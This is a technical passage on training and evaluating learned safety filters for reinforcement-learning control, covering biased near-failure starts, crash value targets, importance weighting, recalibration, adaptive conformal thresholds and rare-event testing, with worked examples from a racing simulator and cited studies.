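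The racing pipeline varies the hand-over times and adds bad actions, which breaks up such patterns. But the warmup drivers tend to stay near the reference path, so the car usually reaches high speed close to it. Training may therefore rarely include a case like a beginner arriving at a corner just as fast but on the wrong side of the track.

Twelve of the 133 numbers in each observation are the driver's steering, throttle and brake inputs from the last four steps. When the learner takes over, all twelve come from the initialisation phase, so in training a dangerous corner often follows erratic steering. The network could learn to treat erratic inputs as a sign of danger. It might then underestimate the danger from a driver who steers smoothly into a corner much too fast.

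These inputs disappear from the observations after four steps. A recorded drive lasts about 110 steps, by the rough estimate given earlier, so fewer than 4% of the recorded steps contain them. But those steps come right after the hand-over, when the car should be closest to the boundary. The effects on speed, position and tyre slip last longer.

An engineer can test for the shortcut by replacing only the twelve inputs in a recorded dangerous state with those of a smooth driver, then recomputing V. If V changes much, the network is relying on the previous driver's habits. Small changes mean little, because the car's acceleration still reflects the original inputs and the edited observation is therefore not perfectly consistent. Using several different drivers to prepare the starts, including some that make smooth mistakes, could prevent the problem.

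### What the learner records at a crash

When crashes are more frequent, the way the program handles the step on which a crash happens also matters more. *ReBound*, the fast-driving work in which a fixed policy returns the car to the track after a collision, compares three ways of computing the value of that step for a learner that maximises a sum of rewards. Let r be the reward for the step, V′ the value of the state after recovery, and n the number of steps recovery takes.

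- If the crash counts as the end of the task, the target is r.
- If the program ignores the recovery time, the target is r + γV′.
- If the program counts the recovery time, as the new method does, the target is r + γⁿ⁺¹V′.

With the published discount of 0.99 and an average recovery of 38 steps, a V′ of 26 contributes 0, 25.7 or 17.6 to the target under the first, second and third methods respectively. The first method therefore adds a penalty that is not in the reward function. The researchers call it the hidden collision penalty, and it is larger when the car recovers faster, because rewards from the later driving would have been discounted less. Under the second method, a crash barely lowers the target apart from the explicit penalty in r.

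The researchers trained five policies per method on each of three simulated tracks and tested each policy ten times. Each test ended at the first collision or after 500 steps. They also tried *reward centring*, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward to keep the values from becoming large.

| Value target after a crash | Tests with a collision, small track | Moscow | Oschersleben |
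|---|---|---|---|
| Task ends | 70% | 87% | 73% |
| Recovery time ignored | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recovery time counted | 50% | 97% | 93% |
| Task ends, with reward centring | 23% | 73% | 63% |
| Recovery time counted, with reward centring | 3% | 30% | 33% |

Ignoring the recovery time produced policies that drove too aggressively and always crashed. Counting it worked well only with reward centring. Without centring, it earned lower average rewards on all three tracks than ending the task did, even though its target was correct.

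The best combination also depended on the learning algorithm. With soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind the racing filter, that combination raised the average reward on two tracks but lowered it from 257 to 187 on the third. On a physical model car, it averaged 2.0 m/s, compared with 1.4 m/s for the version that ends the task, but the researchers trained each version only once. They also assume that the car can always recover.

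The value estimates close to a crash are perhaps more relevant to safety. In the first method, the return drops almost to zero just before a collision. The trained network smoothed out this drop, so its estimates were least accurate there, where accuracy mattered most. When the recovery was counted, the drop was only about a third of the normal value, and the network fit it more closely. A safety learner has to represent the full drop, so it can't make its task easier by counting the recovery.

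A learner that tracks the worst margin needs the crashed state's margin in its data, so the program has to save that state before the reset replaces it. Suppose the braking car is 1 m from the wall at 40 m/s. On the next step its margin is −0.3 m, and the simulator puts it back at rest, 6 m from the wall. If the program stores the reset state as the next state, the safety Bellman equation takes the smaller of 1 and 6, and the network learns that the car was safe.

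Oh and colleagues' published target uses the margin after the action, so the target for a crash is always negative if the program stores that margin. The formula has no special case for the last step, so it also includes Q in the crashed state. No recorded step begins in such a state, because the episode is over, so the network extrapolates this Q from other states. The formula takes the smaller of the margin and this Q, so a bad estimate can make a crash look worse but never better.

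Episodes end when the car crashes, but also when it has stood still for too long. Giving every final step a crash penalty would teach the network that standing still is as dangerous as hitting a wall.

### Mixing in ordinary starts

The simplest correction is to draw a share ν of all starts from the ordinary start distribution. Every ordinary state is then used as a start at least ν times as often as before. The average squared error over ordinary starts is therefore at most 1/ν times the average over all starts. For example, if the network's average squared error in training is 4 m² (a typical error of 2 m), its average squared error over ordinary starts is at most 4/ν m² (a typical error of 2/√ν m).

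| Share of ordinary starts | Largest possible average squared error over them | Equivalent typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.4 m² | 2.1 m |
| 50% | 8 m² | 2.8 m |
| 5% | 80 m² | 8.9 m |

In Dyna-SAuR, 5% of the cart's starts are ordinary and another 65% come from high-reward runs, so the network's actual error in ordinary driving is probably well below this limit. The limit covers only the average error, so the network could still be very wrong in a few ordinary states.

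In Assetto Corsa, an ordinary episode starts with the car at rest, so it would be more useful to skip the bad actions in some episodes and let the learner take over directly from the racing policy. Starting from states in recorded human drives would be better still, if the simulator could restore them.

Mixing takes little effort and doesn't require knowing the exact frequency of each state, but it only reduces the other biases. If half the episodes use the realistic 5% share of wet roads and the other half use 50%, the overall share is 27.5%, and the network learns a failure probability of 0.29 for the corner instead of 0.135.

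### Weighting the starts

Importance weighting is meant to remove the bias completely. If a state has probability p in training and q in real use, the program multiplies the state's contribution to the loss by q/p. Byrd and Lipton (2018) explain in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that this works on average because the p in the weight cancels the probability of drawing the state, which leaves q.

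Suppose 1% of real starts are dangerous, but an engineer raises their share in training to 50%. The weights are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for a dangerous start and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for an ordinary one. Out of 10,000 training starts, the 5,000 dangerous ones have a total weight of 100 and the 5,000 ordinary ones have 9,900. Dangerous starts therefore make up 1% of the weight in the loss, which matches their real share.

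Unequal weights also make the data less informative overall. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a standard measure of this loss and is about 5,100 here. For estimating a typical average over all starts, the 10,000 weighted starts are about as good as 5,100 unweighted starts drawn at their real frequency.

The changed starts give the engineer a steadier estimate of the dangerous part. An ordinary sample of 10,000 starts would contain about 100 dangerous ones instead of 5,000, so the random error in their average would be about seven times as large. If the program draws training batches of 128 starts at their real frequency, 28% of the batches contain no dangerous start. With the changed starts, an average batch contains 64, with a combined weight of 1.28. The estimate of the ordinary part becomes somewhat noisier, because it relies on 5,000 starts instead of 9,900.

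Full weighting removes the emphasis on danger. A network that can't fit everything will again sacrifice accuracy near the boundary to gain a little in ordinary driving, which the near-failure starts were meant to prevent. Full weighting is therefore suited to estimating how often a policy fails in real use, or to restoring the right mixture of hidden conditions. It suits a safety filter less well, since the filter must have an accurate boundary even if drivers rarely reach it.

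Two compromises keep some of the emphasis on dangerous starts. The first is to weight only the hidden condition and leave speed and position unweighted. For example, if the program has raised rain from 5% to 50% of episodes, it gives wet episodes a weight of 0.1 and dry ones 1.9. The second is to use the square roots of the full weights. If dangerous starts have been raised from 1% to 50%, the square roots are 0.14 for dangerous starts and 1.41 for the rest. Dangerous starts then count for 9% of the loss, compared with 1% under the full weights and 50% without weights.

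Computing the weights also requires knowing p and q. In a simulator with chosen starts, the engineer knows p, and if the same policy drives from then on, every step of an episode can be given the weight of its start. In the racing pipeline, p depends on two racing policies, several random choices and a changing Q, and nobody knows how often human drivers reach each state. *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which studies agents whose experience is heavily skewed towards common situations, likewise argues that a general solution shouldn't depend on knowing how the data are skewed, because this may be hard to infer in real applications. Weighting also can't correct for states where p is zero, such as wet roads in the racing filter's training, because there are no samples of them to weight.

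Even correct weights may have little effect on a neural network. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either class. The weights changed the networks' decisions early on, but the effect faded, and by the end of training most weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in random starting values agreed on 78%. They found the same pattern with other architectures and with a language task.

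Their explanation is that a large network can classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to accept some errors to avoid others. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation both restored some of the weighting's effect, but dropout did not. The L2 penalty is therefore awkward to set, because it changes how strongly the weighting acts but has nothing to do with the real frequency of danger.

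Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explain why the effect fades. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a theoretical analysis in which weights can still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps, partly because they balance the training data against the data in use. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on image data, again found that the effect was strong early and then disappeared.

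It is uncertain how far this applies to a safety learner, because the experiments used classifiers and a safety value network predicts a number. Byrd and Lipton's networks could fit all of their 10,000 training images, but the racing filter's network probably can't fit all of its data. It would then have to accept some errors to reduce others, so the weights should keep some influence. Weights should also matter where identical observations lead to different outcomes, as on the wet and dry roads, because no single prediction can fit both. Nobody seems to have tested either point on a safety value function.

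### Recalibrating after training

An engineer can also leave the training data biased and adjust the network's output afterwards. For a critic that predicts the probability of failure, the adjustment is simple if training changed only the proportion of failures. Suppose half of the training cases end in failure, compared with 1% in real use. The odds of failure in real use are then 1/99 of the network's predicted odds. A prediction of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. A prediction of 99% becomes 50%.

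The formula assumes that the failures and safe cases in training each resemble real ones. Near-failure starts usually break this assumption because they also change which kinds of failure occur. For example, a filter trained mostly on missed braking points is trained on different crashes from those that happen when two cars race side by side.

For a network that predicts the worst margin, the engineer can change the value at which the filter intervenes. If the network overestimates V by up to 10 m near the boundary in tests, the filter can take over at 10 m instead of zero. The engineer can use conformal methods to set this offset from test data with a statistical guarantee.

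A single offset works poorly when the errors vary by location. Suppose the network overestimates V by 10 m at a hairpin and underestimates it by 10 m at a fast bend. An offset that corrects the hairpin error makes the filter intervene at the bend while the driver still has 20 m to spare. A separate offset for each corner would fix this, but each would need its own test data. Recalibration also can't distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one if the network gives both the same value. That requires more training data from those states or, if the current sensors can't detect the difference, a better sensor.

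## How should a learner trained this way be tested?

Tests should measure task completion as well as safety, because a filter can keep a car safe by never letting it leave the start line. In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh and colleagues found a milder case when they tested filters on a simulated four-legged robot that had to jump across a 25 cm gap. With the filter designed only to avoid failure, the robot stayed safe in 85.6% of 1,000 episodes but reached the far side in only 0.8%. With their new filter, it stayed safe in 86.9% and reached the far side in 89.7%.

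The two filters would have looked equally good if judged by safety rate alone. A learner trained near failure can also become good at rescues that drivers rarely need, or so cautious that it keeps intervening needlessly. An engineer therefore has to separately measure crashes in ordinary use, rescues from danger, and needless interventions.

### Ordinary and near-failure test starts

Suppose filter A prevents a crash in 90% of near-failure states and filter B in 99%, and drivers reach such a state once in 1,000 runs. The car then crashes once in 10,000 runs with A and once in 100,000 with B. In a test of 1,000 ordinary runs, A has a 90% chance of no crashes and B a 99% chance, so the test will probably show no difference. If the engineer starts 500 runs in near-failure states, A will have about 50 crashes and B about 5.

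The near-failure test doesn't show how many crashes to expect in use, though, because that also depends on how often drivers get the car into danger. If beginners reach a near-failure state five times per run, the car will crash in 41% of runs with A and 5% with B. The ordinary test should therefore use the kind of drivers the filter is meant for.

The near-failure test states should come from episodes that the learner hasn't trained on. It is better to set aside complete episodes, or all the data from certain corners or drivers, than random steps from a training episode. At 40 m/s and 30 steps a second, neighbouring steps are only 1.3 m apart, so the learner would have seen almost the same states in training. The engineer also shouldn't choose test states by the learner's own Q, because the test would then leave out the dangers that the network fails to recognise.

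If the simulator can't restore states, a scripted driver can create the test cases by braking 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 seconds too late at each corner, then handing control to the filter. Some of these cases will be unrecoverable, so the success rate will understate the filter's skill, but testing two filters on the same cases still gives a fair comparison.

Oh and colleagues used this kind of pairing in their simulated races, running every filter on the same 1,000 random seeds. They compared safety rates with McNemar's test, which counts only the races in which one filter had a collision and the other didn't, because a race in which both collide doesn't show which is safer.

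### A fair comparison with plain resets

To find out whether warmup or chosen starts helped, an engineer also has to train a learner without them. Nobody has reported doing this for the Assetto Corsa filter. Both learners should get the same amount of simulator time, including steps the program doesn't record.

The racing filter recorded only about a quarter of its three weeks of driving, or 12.8 million steps. A plain learner should get the same three weeks, in which it could record about 54 million steps at 30 steps a second. If the warmup drivers had to be trained specially, their training time should count too. A third learner, with warmup but no bad actions, would separate the effects of the two phases.

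Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds. A thousand test races measure one network precisely, but they don't show how much results vary between training runs. If two versions are equally good and the engineer trains each three times, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three networks of the first version will beat all three of the second. With five runs each, the chance falls to 1 in 252. Five runs of all three versions would take 45 weeks on one machine, or three weeks on 15 machines.

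### Counting needless interventions

For the braking car, an intervention is clearly unnecessary if the driver still has 50 m to spare. In a full racing simulator nobody knows the true V, but the engineer can let people drive without help while the filter runs in the background and records when it would have taken over.

Suppose the filter signals that it would take over, but the driver keeps accelerating for another half-second and still gets the car round the corner. The signal came at least half a second too early, because the car was still recoverable when that half-second ended. A crash doesn't prove that the signal was well timed, since a better driver might have saved the car, so this method gives only a minimum count of early interventions.

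A gradual filter is designed to act before the last moment, so the engineer should also record how strongly it changes the driver's actions. Otherwise, a slight touch of the brakes would count the same as a full stop.

### Checking against an exact solution

If a system has only a few state variables, the engineer can compute the true safe set and check the learner against it. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simulated car that always moves at 1 m/s and can only steer. Its state is two position coordinates and a heading.

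Their filter takes overhead images of the car as input. The user gives it another image showing a situation to avoid, so the failure set can change without retraining. In this experiment, the car fails if it comes within 0.5 m of the position shown in that image.

Two tests used a solution of the problem computed on a grid. The first compared the learned value function's classifications of states as safe or unsafe with the true ones, over all positions and headings, for 50 different pictures. The second started the fallback policy in 250 states that the grid solution showed to be safe. Any failure from these states is due to the policy, because a rescue was possible.

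The table shows results for several filters. Agrawal and colleagues don't state whether "positive" means safe or unsafe, but the scores imply that about 78% of the tested states are positive, which is consistent only with "positive" meaning safe.

| Filter | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Successful rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true state, one fixed failure set | 3.0% | 1.8% | 96.0% |
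| Knows the true state, any failure set | 5.0% | 2.3% | 98.8% |
| Sees pictures, one fixed failure set | 4.1% | 2.9% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe (sees pictures, any failure set) | 8.2% | 3.4% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the similarity network | 48.0% | 0.9% | 83.6% |
| AnySafe using only the similarity network's output | 11.3% | 9.0% | 50.4% |

The similarity network, which Agrawal and colleagues call a failure projector, learns to estimate how close the car is to the position in the user's picture. Without it, the filter accepted almost half of the unsafe states. Its F1 score, a common summary of classification accuracy, was still 0.933, compared with 0.971 for the full method, because most of the tested states were safe and the filter accepted nearly all of those.

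The last row shows why the value and the fallback policy need separate tests. This filter classified most states correctly, but its fallback policy failed in about half of the rescues. Agrawal and colleagues explain that the similarity network's output describes position but not details such as heading. A car beside an obstacle needs a different rescue depending on whether it is driving towards the obstacle or away from it.

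AnySafe failed in 19 of the 250 rescues, four fewer than the picture-based filter with a fixed failure set. That difference could easily be due to chance.

This kind of test doesn't extend to a full racing simulator, which has far too many state variables for a grid. The solver also needs the result of each action from every grid point, which would require placing the car in each of those states. The Assetto Corsa reset can't place the car in any state where it is moving.

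The small car is always at full speed, so it also avoids the main problem of an uninformative reset. A more relevant small test would give the car a variable speed and start it at rest. An engineer could then train it with and without warmup and measure exactly how far each learned boundary is from the true one.

### When new drivers reach new states

A learned safety value can pass its tests and still be wrong in use, because a different policy takes the system to different states. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, studied this in CarGoal, a simulated task in which a car drives to a series of goals among obstacles. They trained the safety value on 2,000 recorded drives by a policy that pursued goals and ignored safety. When a filter changed that policy's actions, the car reached states that were rare in the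 recordings. The researchers report that the learned values were wrong in some of these states but don't give the size of the errors.

ACoFi addresses this by adjusting the filter's threshold during the drive. It builds on *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to put a limit on the next one. Suppose an engineer has measured how much the network overestimated V in each of 99 test cases. If the next case comes from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that its overestimate will be no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99. A filter could add that amount to its threshold.

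This guarantee requires that the cases could have come in any order, which isn't true of successive moments in a drive. ACoFi therefore uses an adaptive version of the method. At each step it does the following:

1. It predicts Q for the driver's action and lets the action through only if Q is above the current threshold. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.
2. One step later, it calculates what Q should have been from the margin and the network's value for the new state. It records by how much the prediction was too high, or zero if it wasn't.
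3. It finds a limit q that most of the recorded overestimates don't exceed, and adds q to the threshold. A setting α determines how many overestimates may exceed the limit.
4. If the latest overestimate exceeded its limit, it becomes stricter for the next step. Otherwise it relaxes slightly.

In one experiment, the target for α was 20%. Each overestimate beyond the limit lowered the working value of α by 4 percentage points, and each step without one raised it by 1 point. The two changes balance when one step in five has an overestimate beyond the limit. If the working value falls close to zero, the fallback policy takes over regardless of what the driver does.

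The share of steps beyond the limit is guaranteed to approach the target over a long drive, even if conditions change. With these settings and a starting value of 20%, the share after 1,000 steps is within 1.7 percentage points of the target.

The table shows averages over 25 CarGoal runs of 1,000 steps. A violation here is a step on which the learned safety value is negative.

| Filter | Violations | Steps under fallback policy | Goals reached |
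|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | none | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, target 50% | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, target 10% | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With a target of 10%, ACoFi had one-seventh as many violations as the fixed threshold and used the fallback policy only slightly more. But both filters greatly reduced the number of goals reached.

Huriot and colleagues also tested a simpler car that had to avoid two obstacles. Under the training conditions, ACoFi cut the average number of violations per run from 1.2 to 0. When random disturbances affected both speed and steering, it cut them from 3.4 to 2.4. It used the fallback policy about twice as often as the fixed threshold did under the training conditions, and about 40% more often under both disturbances.

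These results don't show how many collisions ACoFi prevented, because the same network that controlled the filter also determined what counted as a violation. The filter and the violation count can therefore both miss an error that stays constant. Suppose the braking car's network overestimates V by 20 m throughout the approach. At 40 m/s, the filter lets the driver continue until 80 m from the wall, 20 m too late. As the car brakes, each new estimate agrees with the last, so (ignoring the discount) ACoFi records no error before the car hits the wall at about 18 m/s.

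The average over time can also hide errors near failure. In the earlier crash from rest, only 3% of the steps were near failure, so the network could meet a 20% target even if it was badly wrong on every near-failure step. Testing the racing filter would require recording errors separately for different levels of danger and counting real crashes.

### What a clean record proves

If a filter has no failures in n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound p is the rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

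(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for complications they haven't yet seen, provided there are more than 30 cases. A thousand clean runs give an upper bound of about 0.3% per run, or one failure in 333. To lower the bound to one in a million, the engineer needs three million clean runs, which would take about 417 days at 12 seconds each.

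The runs have to be independent and resemble real use. A thousand laps by ten drivers don't count as a thousand independent runs, because each driver tends to repeat the same mistakes. The racing trial had 29 drivers in each group. If all 29 drivers in a group that size finished without a failure, the upper bound on the chance of a failure with a new driver would still be about 10%. By the same calculation, if five separately trained networks all pass, the upper bound on the chance that the next one will fail is 45%.

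### Making rare failures common without bias

Liu and Feng estimate that an ordinary safety test of a self-driving car needs hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A test can be much shorter if it makes dangerous events more common and then corrects for this in the result. The correction uses the same kind of weights as importance weighting in training, but here they are used to estimate a failure rate.

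Suppose racing drivers brake too late on 2% of their approaches to a corner, and a test raises this to 40%. Each late approach gets a weight of 0.02/0.4 = 0.05, and each normal one 0.98/0.6 = 1.63. If the test has 1,000 approaches, and 8 of the 400 late ones end in a crash but none of the others do, the estimated crash rate is 8 × 0.05/1,000, or 0.04%. An ordinary test would need 20,000 approaches to produce 8 crashes on average.

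The weights become hard to use when a test changes many actions, because a run's weight is the product of the weights for those actions. If a test doubles the probability of the chosen action on 20 successive steps, the run's weight is about one in a million. A few runs with large weights can then dominate the estimate.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) avoids this by changing the traffic only at critical moments. The surrounding vehicles normally behave as they do in recorded traffic. When a crash could happen soon, a neural network sets the probability that the most critical vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The program later weights each crash by the probability of the vehicles' actions in ordinary traffic divided by their probability in the test.

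This network, like a safety filter, has little informative data to train on. The researchers therefore discard non-critical steps and connect the remaining ones, so that information about a crash passes directly from one critical step to the previous one. On a simulated two-lane motorway, this removed 99.78% of the steps. As in Liu and Feng's analysis, discarding steps introduces no bias if they contribute nothing on average.

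The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
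| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

In the track tests, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The speed-ups exclude the work of training the traffic. On the 400 m motorway, the crash rate rose from 1.58 in 10 million runs to 3.2 in 1,000. After weighting, the estimates agreed with those from 234 million ordinary simulated runs, within the precision of the test.

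The estimate is unbiased only if every crash that can happen in ordinary traffic can also happen in the test. The engineer must also know how likely each changed action is in real use. Feng and colleagues obtained these probabilities from large recordings of traffic. They varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so their result doesn't cover crashes caused by bad weather, for example.

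In the same study, training the traffic on data from its own latest behaviour made crashes more frequent during training but led to an underestimate of the crash rate in the test. Collecting the data with a fixed behaviour corrected the underestimate. A high crash rate during training is therefore not evidence that the final estimate is right.

To test the racing filter, the engineer could make the driver's mistakes more common, since Assetto Corsa doesn't allow control of the opponents. This would require recordings of enough drivers to estimate how often people make each mistake at the speeds and corners in the test.

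The engineer also has to keep testing normal approaches. In the example above, 600 of them produced no crashes, which leaves an upper bound of 0.5% on their crash rate, more than ten times the overall estimate of 0.04%. The overall estimate is convincing only if the engineer runs many more normal approaches or has other evidence that a car that brakes on time is safe.
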